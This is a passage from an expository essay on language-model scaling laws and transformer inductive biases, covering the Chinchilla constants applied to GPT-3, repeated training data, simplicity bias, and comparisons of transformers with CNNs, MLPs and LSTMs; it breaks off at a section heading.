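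In this account, more text reduces sampling noise, which resembles averaging away variance. The loss falls much more slowly than 1/D, though, because the improvement comes from longer-range patterns that emerge once the noise is low enough.

### Why the exponent can't settle it

Later theory has made the distinction between the two cases less sharp. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, stress that they "are *not* different scaling regimes". At any given point, either the amount of data or the number of parameters is the limiting quantity. The loss falls with a small exponent as the limiting quantity increases and with an exponent of 1 as the other increases, so the same model can show both rates.

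Kaplan and colleagues' joint formula for size and data already works this way:

L = [(Nc/N)^0.74 + Dc/D]^0.103

Here N is the number of parameters, and Nc and Dc are fitted constants. When data are scarce, the second term dominates and the loss falls as 1/D^0.103. When data are plentiful, the extra loss from having a finite dataset falls as 1/D. The team chose this form partly because it expected overfitting to follow the variance of the dataset, though it said it would not have trusted that argument without measurements.

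With their constants, GPT-3 falls between the two extremes. Its loss would be about 6% above what the same model could reach with unlimited text, and ten times as much text would remove about five sixths of that excess. This extrapolates the formula to a model more than a hundred times larger than any they trained for it.

A small exponent doesn't rule out variance either. In Lin and colleagues' formula, a model with many coefficients has a variance proportional to N^(1/a)/N. If a is 2, the variance falls only as 1/√N, because more data also lets the model use more directions, each of which adds some noise. Atanasov and colleagues found a related case in simplified networks, where variance from the random choice of features limits performance even though the parameters outnumber the data points.

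The exponent of 1 has also proved hard to reproduce. In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on standard image collections under conditions where Bahri and colleagues' theory predicts 1, and got about 0.5. They suggested that learning rates and starting values might explain the difference. So the small exponents are good evidence that simple averaging isn't the main effect of data, but they can't show how much variance is left.

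### The Chinchilla formula applied to GPT-3

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models in 2022 to find the best way to spend a computing budget. They are the source of the name Chinchilla, after a 70-billion-parameter model they trained according to their findings. One of their methods was to fit the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

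where E is the floor, the second term is the loss that comes from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss that comes from having too few training tokens. With the constants in their paper, E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For GPT-3, the size term is 406.4/(175 billion)^0.34, or about 0.06, and the data term is 410.7/(300 billion)^0.28, or about 0.25. By this reckoning, GPT-3 lost four times as much from a shortage of tokens as from a shortage of parameters.

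The constants turned out to be faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by the research group Epoch AI, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published figure and fitted the formula again. They found two errors in the original. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. Epoch AI's constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Applying all three versions to GPT-3 gives:

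| Constants | Floor | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss | Gain from ten times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 1.69 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.12 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 1.98 | 0.11 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 2.01 | 0.08 |

The refit nearly halves the data term and adds most of the difference to the floor. Even then, having too few tokens adds about twice as much to GPT-3's loss as having too few parameters. Ten times as many parameters would have lowered its loss by only 0.03 under any of the three versions.

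GPT-3 trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla trained on about 20, which is also the best ratio under Epoch AI's constants. With GPT-3's computing power, a ratio of 20 would mean a model of about 51 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. The corrected formulas predict that this model's loss would have been only 0.02 to 0.03 lower than GPT-3's.

These figures are rough. The largest models used to fit the formula had about 16 billion parameters, a tenth of GPT-3's, and trained on different text. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in training setup and curve fitting can significantly change the conclusions. The practical advice has held up better than the constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examined the original analysis and confirmed its guidance on how to divide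 computing power between model size and data.

Splitting the loss into a size term and a data term is an approximation. *Skaling* (2026) compared the Chinchilla formula, which splits the loss this way, with one in which the effects of size and data depend on each other, as in Kaplan and colleagues' formula. The second formula usually fitted better. On one large set of training runs, its error in extrapolating to bigger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's.

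The data term includes everything that improves as D rises, including finer structure, lower variance and longer training, so even an exact data term would not measure variance alone. In single-pass training, D measures both how many different tokens a model has seen and how much it has trained. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula of the same form using the number of training steps instead of the amount of data, and it described their training curves well. GPT-3's data term might therefore largely reflect that training stopped early.

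### New text or more training

Repeating text adds training steps without adding new tokens, so it separates the effects of the two. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models of up to 8.7 billion parameters this way. One copy of the largest model trained once on 178 billion different tokens, and another trained four times on 44 billion tokens, for about the same total. The second copy's final loss was only 0.5% higher.

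That penalty is small compared with the difference the Chinchilla formula predicts. With either set of corrected constants, a single pass over 44 billion tokens should end 5 to 6% worse than a single pass over 178 billion. Training longer on the same 44 billion tokens removed most of that difference. At this scale, then, roughly nine tenths of what the formula attributes to data came from extra training and only about a tenth from new text. If data had helped mainly by providing a larger sample to average over, repeating the same sample should have recovered much less.

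But repetition stops working eventually, and the way it fails looks more like variance. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of fresh tokens that a repeated dataset is worth. With U different tokens and R repetitions after the first pass, it is

U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

Four passes over the same text are worth about 3.7 passes over fresh text, and sixteen are worth about 10.5. No amount of repetition is worth more than 16 passes over fresh text. In practice repetition can do worse, since the loss of models that went through their text 44 times began to rise partway through training.

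Chai and Xiong measured this decline in more detail in 2026, using models of 23 million to 361 million parameters. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh token at every size and budget they tried. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes for models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes for models with 300 tokens per parameter. Of the runs that repeated data and had a comparison, about a quarter ended up worse than a single pass over the same text.

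They also measured how much worse a repeated run did than a run on the same number of fresh tokens. The extra loss was

0.0203 × ((R − 1) × N/U)^1.07

in bits per byte, where R now counts all the passes, N is the number of parameters and U the number of different tokens. The exponent is close to 1, so doubling the amount of different text roughly halves the penalty, and doubling the parameters roughly doubles it. That is the pattern of the least-squares formula, σ² × p/n. Chai and Xiong don't describe the penalty as variance, but it behaves the way the second and third premises say variance should.

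The formula also helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether repetition harms larger models more. If the text is fixed at a billion tokens, it does. The best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. If the text grows in proportion to the model, the best number hardly changes, staying at around four passes for web text. Code, which is more predictable than prose, tolerated fewer repetitions.

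### When text is scarce

These experiments suggest that variance becomes important when a large model goes over a small body of text many times. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tested how far this variance can be reduced with unlimited computing power but only 200 million tokens. Averaging the predictions of several independently trained models, which reduces the variance from different random starts, reached a significantly lower loss than making a single model ever larger. The full recipe, which also used repetition, larger models and penalties against overfitting, matched the paper's baseline with about a fifth of the data.

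Averaging the separately trained models helped, which it could not have done if they had all made the same predictions, so variance was clearly responsible for some of their error. Comparing the losses of models trained from different random starts, the usual way of looking for variance, would have missed much of it. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that loss varies by only about 0.02 from one random start to another, but two models can have the same loss and still predict different next words.

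GPT-3, by contrast, was trained on 300 billion tokens, most of them only once. Current training sets are larger, at well over a trillion tokens according to Cagnetta and colleagues. Repetition is nonetheless becoming more common because, as *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes, the amount of text on the web grows roughly linearly while the computing power for training grows exponentially.

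Without the usual penalties against overfitting, a fixed body of text limits how large a useful model can be. Chai and Xiong trained without these penalties, and their formulas put the lowest loss for 500 million tokens at about 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes through the text. Using more computing power than that makes the result worse. With strong penalties and averaging, the loss can keep falling as models grow, so how well a large model does on scarce text depends partly on the preferences its developers add during training.

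## What a transformer assumes before training

The claim's first premise is that transformers have little about language built in. This is true in the sense that nothing in the design refers to nouns, verbs or phrases. But the design does make assumptions about how the parts of an input relate to each other, and a transformer with random weights already favours some functions heavily over others.

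### What the design assumes

In the attention step, the network multiplies each token's list of numbers by three tables of weights to produce a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it scores that token's query against the key of every token it can draw on. It raises e to the power of each score, divides each result by their total to get shares that add up to one, and averages the values in those proportions. With scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first token supplies 79% of the result and the other two split the rest equally.

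A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a pattern it learns at the start of a document can also work in the middle. The same weights can also process inputs of any length. As Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, this is why a transformer has any chance of handling inputs longer than those it trained on.

Attention by itself has no information about word order. If the earlier tokens were shuffled, the weighted average it computes would be the same. The network gets information about order from position codes, which are numbers it adds to each token's vector to mark its place. Models like GPT-3 also get some information about order from the rule that a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

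Attention can link distant words as easily as neighbouring ones. Recurrent networks, the usual design for language before transformers, read one token at a time and update a running summary. A word nine places back affects the current one only if its trace survives nine updates, which favours short links. Human languages also favour short links. Hill (2024) notes in *The Bittersweet Lesson* that across many languages the most common distance between two words that depend on each other is one, and the median is one or two. Transformers therefore outperform recurrent networks despite lacking an assumption that suits language.

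Hill argues that short links are so common that any good learner will pick them up from the data, while a built-in preference for them makes the rare long ones harder to learn. He suspects that much of the transformer's advantage comes from those rare cases, though he offers no measurements of his own. He also thinks designers will still need new assumptions as long as data and computing power are limited, and he counts attention itself as a useful one.

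### A preference for functions that change little

Researchers often study a network's preferences on strings of ones and zeros, where they can define everything exactly. The sensitivity of a function at a given string is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped one at a time. Averaging over all strings gives the function's average sensitivity. For strings of 40 bits:

| Function | Average sensitivity |
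|---|---|
| Parity (is the number of ones even?) | 40 |
| Answers chosen at random | 20 |
| Majority (are there more ones than zeros?) | 5.0 |
| Parity of four particular bits | 4 |
| Value of the first bit | 1 |

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared untrained transformers with untrained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*. When they drew the weights uniformly at random from a wide range, the transformers mostly computed functions of very low sensitivity, and the LSTMs did so much less often. With the starting weights that developers use in practice, both had low sensitivity, though the transformers' was somewhat lower.

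An untrained network's biases matter because training examples can't erase them. Suppose someone drew random networks until one fit every example. If two functions fit equally well but one was a thousand times more common among untrained networks, the search would be a thousand times more likely to end at that one. Real training adjusts one network step by step, but Bhattamishra and colleagues cite evidence that it arrives at each function about as often as this random search would.

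They then trained transformers and LSTMs on 30,000 strings of 40 bits, a tiny fraction of the 1.1 trillion or so possible strings. When the task was parity of all 40 bits, the LSTMs learned the rule easily and the transformers struggled even to fit the training examples. When the task was parity of only four of the bits, the transformers learned the rule, while the LSTMs got every training example right but scored close to chance on new strings. The transformers learned the four-bit rule even when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. They also learned it from as few as 2,500 examples, though with 1,000 they failed in every run.

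The two designs reached opposite results from the same data, but low sensitivity may not be the reason. Bhattamishra and colleagues say it doesn't directly explain the transformers' success on the four-bit task. The two designs also did about equally well on similar tasks with strings of varying length, and the transformers did not consistently end up less sensitive on two collections of film reviews.

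On other real text, transformers were much less sensitive than LSTMs to changes in single tokens. Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, trained a transformer and an LSTM with the same number of layers to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. When they added random noise to one token at a time, the LSTM's answer flipped 15% of the time and the transformer's 0.2%. On a second dataset, of question pairs, the figures were 9% and 3%. The LSTMs reacted most to noise in the last few tokens, while the transformers reacted about evenly across the text, apart from a special marker at its start. That fits Hill's account of the two designs. However, these small classification tasks don't show how strong the preference is in a model that predicts the next word.

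### Why transformers rarely learn parity

Researchers have shown that a transformer can compute parity with the right weights, yet training almost never finds such weights for long strings. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this in terms of how the network would have to work:

1. Attention takes averages. In a string of n tokens, flipping one bit typically changes an average by about 1/n, which is a tenth for ten tokens and a thousandth for a thousand.
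2. In parity, every flip must reverse the answer. The network therefore has to magnify a change of size 1/n until it decides the output, and it has to magnify it more as the strings get longer.
3. Very large weights can do some of this. Otherwise the work falls to layer normalisation, a step that divides each token's list by the standard deviation of its entries. If the entries are almost identical, the standard deviation is close to zero, and dividing by it makes tiny differences enormous.
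4. The entries are almost identical only if the weights make nearly everything else cancel out. A small random nudge to the weights spoils this. The standard deviation returns to an ordinary size, and the magnification disappears along with most of the sensitivity.

Hahn and Rofin prove a lower bound on how much a tiny change to a transformer's weights alters its output on long inputs. If the network is wide enough for its depth and its answers are exactly +1 and −1, the average squared change is at least s/n, minus a term that shrinks quickly as the network gets wider. Here s is the average sensitivity of the function and n is the input length. For parity, s/n is 1, the same squared error as a network that always outputs 0. It is 1/n for the first bit and roughly 1/√n for majority, so for these functions the bound approaches zero on long strings and doesn't rule out learning them. When Hahn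 and Rofin trained transformers on longer and longer strings, the solutions for parity became increasingly fragile, while those for majority barely changed.

Weights that compute parity are therefore like isolated points, with nothing similar around them to guide training there. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, made this precise for random weights. They call a string's sensitivity zero if no single flip changes the answer. They proved that for all long enough inputs, a random transformer has, with probability 1, at least

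N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of sensitivity zero, where N is the length of the input, D the number of entries in each token's list and L the number of layers. Parity has no such strings, so a random transformer has no chance of computing it on long inputs. The result isn't just a side effect of there being more insensitive functions than sensitive ones, because a function chosen at random has only about a 63% chance of having even one such string.

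"Long enough" can be very long, though. The value of the first bit also has no strings of sensitivity zero, so the theorem rules it out as well, yet Kövér and colleagues' own transformers learned it reliably at moderate lengths. For a network with the dimensions of GPT-2's smallest version (768 entries and 12 layers), the formula gives about N^27. That is more than the total number of strings, 2^N, until N passes 200 or so, so the theorem can't apply to shorter strings. The bias is real, but the proof gives little indication of the length at which it begins to matter.

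### A preference for short programs

Sensitivity doesn't fully explain which tasks are easy or hard for transformers. Copying a list is easy for them if every item is different and hard if items repeat. Zhou and colleagues trained transformers to copy lists of up to 40 items. When no item occurred twice, the models copied lists of 50 perfectly. When the lists contained only two different symbols, the models failed at lengths they had not been trained on.

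Their explanation uses RASP, a programming language in which every operation corresponds to something a transformer layer can do. It has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. If no item repeats, a short program can copy the list by finding the last copied item in the original and outputting whatever came after it. If items repeat, that lookup is ambiguous, and the program has to calculate positions instead.

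Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer will usually handle inputs longer than those it trained on if a short program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough to rule out shorter, incorrect programs. The programs are written in RASP-L, a restricted version of the RASP programming language that forbids most arithmetic on positions. In their tests, transformers handled longer inputs on the four tasks with short programs (counting, sorting, finding the most common item and copying distinct items) and failed on the three without (addition, parity and copying with repeats). On addition and parity, they did no better than chance once the inputs were five tokens longer than in training.

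The conjecture's success depends heavily on the choice of restrictions. Hahn and Rofin prove that parity has a simple program in the original RASP, so the conjecture gets parity right only because RASP-L leaves out the operations that program needs. More broadly, *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large transformer with random weights probably mixes many computations together chaotically, so training won't necessarily find a short program easily, even if one exists.

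The better evidence for the conjecture comes from redesigned tasks. Zhou and colleagues had the model write down the running parity after each 1 in the string, so each step needed only a simple update. Most models trained on strings of more than 35 bits then got strings of 50 bits exactly right. The redesign changed only the format of the training text and left the network as it was.

### Indifference to word order

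The third preference follows from the weights containing no information about order. Lavie, Gur-Ari and Ringel (2024), in *Towards Understanding Inductive Bias in Transformers*, analysed a simplified one-layer transformer with infinitely many units, which makes it possible to calculate how strongly the untrained network favours each function. Each function in a suitable set has a strength λ. The strengths add up to about 1, and learning a function takes about σ²/λ examples, where σ² is the noise variance.

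Since the starting position codes are random, the untrained network on average treats all orderings of the earlier tokens alike. Functions that turn into one another when the tokens are shuffled must therefore have the same strength. For example, shuffling can turn whether the third token is "not" into whether the seventh token is "not". A text of n tokens has about n functions of this sort, so each can have a strength of at most about 1/n, and learning one takes at least on the order of n examples. Functions that depend on a combination of two particular positions come in families of about n², so learning one takes at least on the order of n² examples. The number of times "not" occurs is the same in any order, so it belongs to no large family, and the network can learn it from a number of examples that doesn't grow with n.

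In a text of a thousand tokens, these differences amount to factors of a thousand and a million. They would be a serious handicap if meaning depended mostly on exact positions. Lavie and colleagues found that the simplest statistics of a collection of Wikipedia articles were nearly unchanged when the tokens were shuffled. That is hard to reconcile with Cagnetta and colleagues' finding that the links between tokens weaken steadily with distance, a pattern that shuffling would destroy. Word order also matters in sentences like "dog bites man". However, the theory describes a transformer before training. Training can change the position codes, and Lavie and colleagues note that the trained network need not share the symmetry.

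### Whether one set of preferences suits every task

If a transformer has strong inductive biases, the "no free lunch" theorems imply that they must be wrong for some problems. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, measured how wrong they are by tuning the architecture. A transformer applies fixed nonlinear functions to its internal values, and without them it would be little more than a linear model. The team replaced these functions with adjustable ones, tuned them for one dataset using data that the weights were not trained on, and froze them. They then trained new models from scratch with the frozen functions.

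On eight small tasks, such as addition, copying and matching brackets, the tuned designs did far better than the standard transformer. On addition, they trained two to three times as fast. But most of the gains didn't carry over to other tasks, where many of the tuned designs did worse than the standard transformer.

On language, by contrast, the tuned designs brought small improvements that mostly held up from one dataset to another. On the TinyStories collection, they predicted the next token better in 11 of 12 model sizes, usually by less than one percentage point and at most by 2.4. The gains were somewhat larger on computer code than on prose. Alternatives to the exponential rule in attention barely matched it or did worse.

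So the standard transformer is close to a good design for prose but far from one for arithmetic, perhaps because researchers spent years keeping the variants that worked well on text. The models were tiny, and Teney and colleagues accept that the differences may fade with more data. They also tuned each design for a single dataset, so it is still unknown whether one design could do well on both prose and arithmetic.

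### Impossible languages

None of these preferences concerns grammar directly. Linguists have tested for grammatical preferences with "impossible languages", which follow rules that no human language uses, such as placing a marker by counting words. Noam Chomsky and others have argued that language models learn such languages as easily as real ones and therefore reveal nothing about human language.

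In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested whether a transformer learns impossible languages as well as it learns English. They made the impossible languages by altering English text, with changes ranging from random shuffles to rules based on counting word positions. They then trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on each language and on normal English. The models learned the impossible languages less well than English, with higher perplexity on held-out text throughout training.

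Three replies in 2025 found the effect weaker, absent or irrelevant:

- *Anything Goes?* (2025) extended the test to more languages, and compared real ones with both impossible variants and variants that no known language uses. Small GPT-2 models usually had lower perplexity on the real languages, but the difference was sometimes not statistically significant, especially late in training. Perplexity separated the two groups with a score of 0.75, so they overlapped. The models did show some preference for the word orders that human languages use within noun phrases.
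- *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) used a similar method with many new alterations and several languages. It found that GPT-2 did not distinguish possible from impossible languages.
- *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that the average difference is beside the point. If a model learns even some impossible languages well, it can't be a good model of how children learn. It also argues that a model's difficulty in learning several random languages at once, compared with one, is no evidence against Chomsky.

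*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) again found a large gap. Small GPT-2 models reached a final loss of 0.83 on natural language, 1.63 on a version with an unnatural rule for negation, and 1.81 on a reversed version. The paper's starting hypothesis was that the losses would be equal. Each figure comes from a single training run, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to chance.

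Part of the disagreement may come from using loss as the measure. Randomly shuffling a sentence makes it harder for any learner to predict, because the word order becomes random. For a sentence of ten different words, this can add up to 1.5 nats per word to the loss, even for a perfect model with no preference about grammar. Reversing a sentence destroys no information, so a perfect model would do equally well on the original and reversed versions. A difference in loss between those two is therefore better evidence about the learner, though it could still come from how the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, handles reversed text.

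At most, this evidence supports a mild preference for human-like languages, which depends on the alteration and the test. It doesn't show a built-in grammar of the kind Chomsky proposed for people. Whether trained models prefer grammatical rules based on sentence structure is a separate question, because they could learn this preference from their training text.

### Weak or general-purpose

The first premise doesn't imply that a transformer's assumptions are weak, though it is often read that way. Soft preferences, like the penalty on Wilson's polynomial, can be strong even in a very flexible model. A transformer can express a huge range of functions, but it favors some over others. It can compute parity on 40 bits, but in Bhattamishra and colleagues' experiments it failed to learn this from 30,000 examples, while 2,500 could be enough for the parity of four bits. A learner with weak preferences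 would not show such a difference.

"General-purpose" is the better description of a transformer, as long as it doesn't mean "good at everything". A transformer favours functions whose output few tokens can change, that short parallel programs can compute and that don't depend on exact positions. These preferences are useful for prose, much computer code and, according to Vasudeva and colleagues' measurements, images. They have little to do with the grammar of any language, and they are poorly suited to long sums and running counts.

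The first premise is therefore true of knowledge of language but not of assumptions in general, and the second premise depends on the general claim. If a transformer has strong inductive biases that happen to suit text, it may never have had the high variance that the large training set was supposed to reduce.

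## How much data a built-in assumption is worth

If Goyal and Bengio are right that built-in structure can substitute for training data, we should be able to measure how much data it is worth. The exchange rate is the amount of data a learner needs without a given assumption, divided by the amount it needs to do equally well with it. If a network with the assumption reaches a certain error after 1,000 examples and one without it needs 5,000, the exchange rate at that error is 5.

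The rate can change as the data grow. In the worked example, if the truth is a straight line, the ninth-degree polynomial needs five times as many points as the line at every data size. If the truth is the curve y = x², the polynomial needs 53 points to match a line fitted to 20, a rate of 2.6. The two do equally well with 90 points each. The polynomial needs only 110 points to match a line fitted to 1,000, and with 113 it beats a line fitted to any number of points.

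An exchange rate can therefore take three shapes:

- **Overtaking.** The rate starts above 1 and falls below it, because the assumption helps while data are scarce and gets in the way later.
- **A fixed factor.** The learner without the assumption stays behind by the same multiple, however much data both learners get.
- **A widening gap.** The rate keeps rising, so the learner without the assumption needs more and more extra data.

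When two learners' losses follow power laws with the same exponent, one needs a fixed multiple of the other's data to match its loss. That multiple changes with the amount of data if the exponents differ. Suppose one loss falls as 1/D^0.3 and the other as 1/D^0.2, where D is the number of examples. To match the first learner's loss after D examples, the second needs D^1.5 examples, which is 100 times as many when D is 10,000 and 1,000 times as many when D is a million.

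Few experiments measure the rate directly. Many vary the size of the models or the computing budget instead of the data.

### Images: behind at first, then ahead

The clearest case of a model with fewer built-in assumptions overtaking one with more comes from image recognition. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut each picture into square patches and fed them to an ordinary transformer as if they were words. Convolutional networks, the standard design at the time, have the layout of a picture built into every layer. The Vision Transformer had to learn nearly all of that layout from examples, including which patches are neighbours.

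Google Research's *Transformers for Image Recognition at Scale* reports that the Vision Transformer scored at best 77.9% when trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs. The best convolutional network without extra training images scored 85.8%. After initial training on JFT, Google's in-house collection of 303 million images, the largest Vision Transformer reached 88.55% on ImageNet, and a very large convolutional network with the same initial training reached 87.54%.

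To see how much data this took, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of JFT with 9, 30 and 90 million images. A small Vision Transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that used similar compute at 9 million images, but better at 90 million and above. A larger pair behaved the same way, so the crossover lies somewhere between 9 and 90 million images. The Vision Transformers overfitted more on the small subsets, and the convolutional networks levelled off sooner on the large ones. This matches the second and third premises.

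The crossing point depends on the training recipe. The team added no extra regularization on the smaller subsets because it wanted to compare the designs themselves. More regularization might have let the Vision Transformers catch up with less data.

The networks also learned some of the structure that their designers had not built in. Patches that were close together, or in the same row or column, ended up with similar position codes. Position codes that described the two-dimensional layout from the start brought no significant gain. Hybrids that passed the image through a convolutional network before the transformer did slightly better than pure Vision Transformers at small computing budgets, but not at large ones.

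A Vision Transformer still makes some assumptions about pictures, since it divides them into patches and applies the same weights to each. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, tested a learner that assumes much less. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, takes in the whole picture as one long list of numbers, and every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. It would learn equally well if someone shuffled the pixels of every picture in the same way. The team compared MLPs with ResNet18, a small convolutional network, on four image collections, with and without first training the MLP on 12 million other labelled images:

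| Collection | ResNet18, no pretraining | MLP, no pretraining | MLP after 12 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.2% | 75.4% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 50.4% | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 68.9% | 31.2% | 69.9% |
| ImageNet | 69.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% |

Bachmann and colleagues conclude that scale can compensate for a lack of inductive bias. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the pretrained MLP had seen about 240 times as many images as ResNet18 when it slightly outperformed it, though most of them showed other things. But ResNet18 had no pretraining and would presumably have improved with it, so this isn't a crossing like the Vision Transformer's. On ImageNet the MLP stayed 26 points behind. Some of that gap may be because the team shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels for the MLPs but not for ResNet18.

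For MLPs, the best number of examples grew as C^0.65 and the best number of parameters as C^0.35, where C is the amount of computation used in training. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally for language models. With 100 times the computation, an MLP should get about 20 times the examples and 5 times the parameters, while a language model should get 10 times as many of each.

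Besides new pictures, training on altered copies, such as flipped and cropped versions, also helped. Without these copies, an MLP pretrained on 12 million images scored 69.9% on CIFAR-10, lower than the 75.4% of an MLP trained only on CIFAR-10 with altered copies. A flipped picture of a cat that keeps the label "cat" teaches the network that flipping doesn't matter, so the copies put an assumption into the data.

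### Layout when examples are scarce

Built-in information about layout did not help the Vision Transformer, but it greatly helped a transformer trained on far fewer examples. ARC is a collection of puzzles, each with a different rule. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes an eight-layer transformer trained from random weights on only about a thousand puzzles. After an hour and a half on one graphics card, it solved 44% of the public test puzzles. Its training data included the worked examples from those puzzles, but not the answers.

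The developer gave the network position codes with three coordinates instead of the usual one, and a separate learned vector for each puzzle. Replacing the three-coordinate codes with ordinary ones cut the score to 24%, as did removing the puzzle vectors. The developer also made copies of the puzzles with the colours swapped or the grids rotated or reflected, though the network did surprisingly well without them.

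Learning from many puzzles at once also mattered. When the developer trained a fresh model on each puzzle separately, the score fell to 20%. According to ARC Prize, which runs a competition on these puzzles, that matches the score of CompressARC, a 76,000-parameter network that starts from random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. *arc agi without pretraining*, the essay that introduced CompressARC, presents it as a test of whether lossless compression can produce intelligent behaviour by itself.

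Coordinates nearly doubled the score with a thousand puzzles, while similar information made no significant difference to a network that could learn from millions of photographs. This isn't a clean comparison, because the tasks differ and ARC requires exact positions, while photographs usually don't. Still, the results are what one would expect if a network can learn layout from data but needs a lot of data to do so. Large language models, trained on vastly more material, have now saturated the first two versions of ARC.

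### Text: transformers against recurrent networks

For language, the closest comparison is between transformers and LSTMs, recurrent networks that favour links between nearby words. Kaplan and colleagues trained both on the same text with the same context length. LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but they did worse on later tokens. Early tokens have little text before them, so a preference for nearby words does no harm there. Kaplan and colleagues varied the number of parameters but not the text, so their comparison can't show how much training data this preference is worth.

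In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained transformers and single-layer LSTMs of about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformers to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The team extrapolates to about 77 times at the computing budgets of 2017. If both designs split their budgets between parameters and tokens in the same ratio, the LSTMs need roughly the square root of these multiples in tokens, or about 3, 5 and 9 times as many as the transformers.

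The LSTM, which has the extra assumption, falls behind in this comparison and was already behind at the smallest scale tested. If it is ever ahead, that is only at sizes smaller than anyone would use for language modelling. The exact figures are less certain, because Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on how LSTMs scale and accept that better settings might narrow the gap.

In the same experiments, the team also took a modern transformer and undid four improvements made since 2017, to its activation functions, normalisation, position codes and learning-rate schedule. The older version needed more computing power to reach the same loss, by a multiple that hardly changed with scale because its loss fell at nearly the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain from all the improvements of this kind that they considered at about 2.6 times.

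The theory from Cagnetta and colleagues gives a reason to expect fixed factors, because in it the exponent of the scaling law depends only on statistics of the text. If that is right, a better design can shift the curve but can't make it steeper. LSTMs may be an exception because they lose information about distant words, however much text they train on. Gundlach and colleagues measured computing power, while the theory concerns the amount of data, so the two results don't strictly conflict.

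### Rankings that change with size

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, compared ten designs by training more than 100 models, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. Every model took the same number of training steps on the same collection of web text, so this experiment varied size and computing power but not data. These are the losses on held-out text for four of the designs:

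| Size | Standard transformer | Evolved Transformer | Lightweight convolutions | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.50 | 2.88 |
| Small | 2.02 | 2.04 | 2.10 | 2.44 |
| Base | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.95 | 2.23 |
| Large | 1.61 | 1.62 | 1.76 | 2.16 |
| XL | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.75 | – |

The Evolved Transformer, found by automated search, combines attention with convolutions. It was slightly ahead of the standard Transformer at the smallest size and behind at all the others. On the SuperGLUE language tests, after fine-tuning, it led by 0.9 points at the second-smallest size and trailed by 3.2 at the largest. The largest two models weren't perfectly matched, since the Evolved Transformer had 2.2 billion parameters and the standard one had 2.9 billion, though the Evolved Transformer did more computation per pass.

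Lightweight convolutions use only nearby words, which is an even stronger assumption than an LSTM's. They started 0.03 behind the standard transformer and ended 0.26 behind. Performer, which replaces attention with a cheaper approximation, was far behind from the start, and it improved by only 0.07 from Base to Large, compared with 0.14 for the standard transformer.

Tay and colleagues found that the standard transformer improved most reliably with size, even though some other designs beat it at particular sizes. A small experiment can therefore favour a design that does worse at larger sizes. Among the smallest models, for example, a standard transformer performed almost the same as one that used convolutions instead of attention.

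### Running totals: a widening gap

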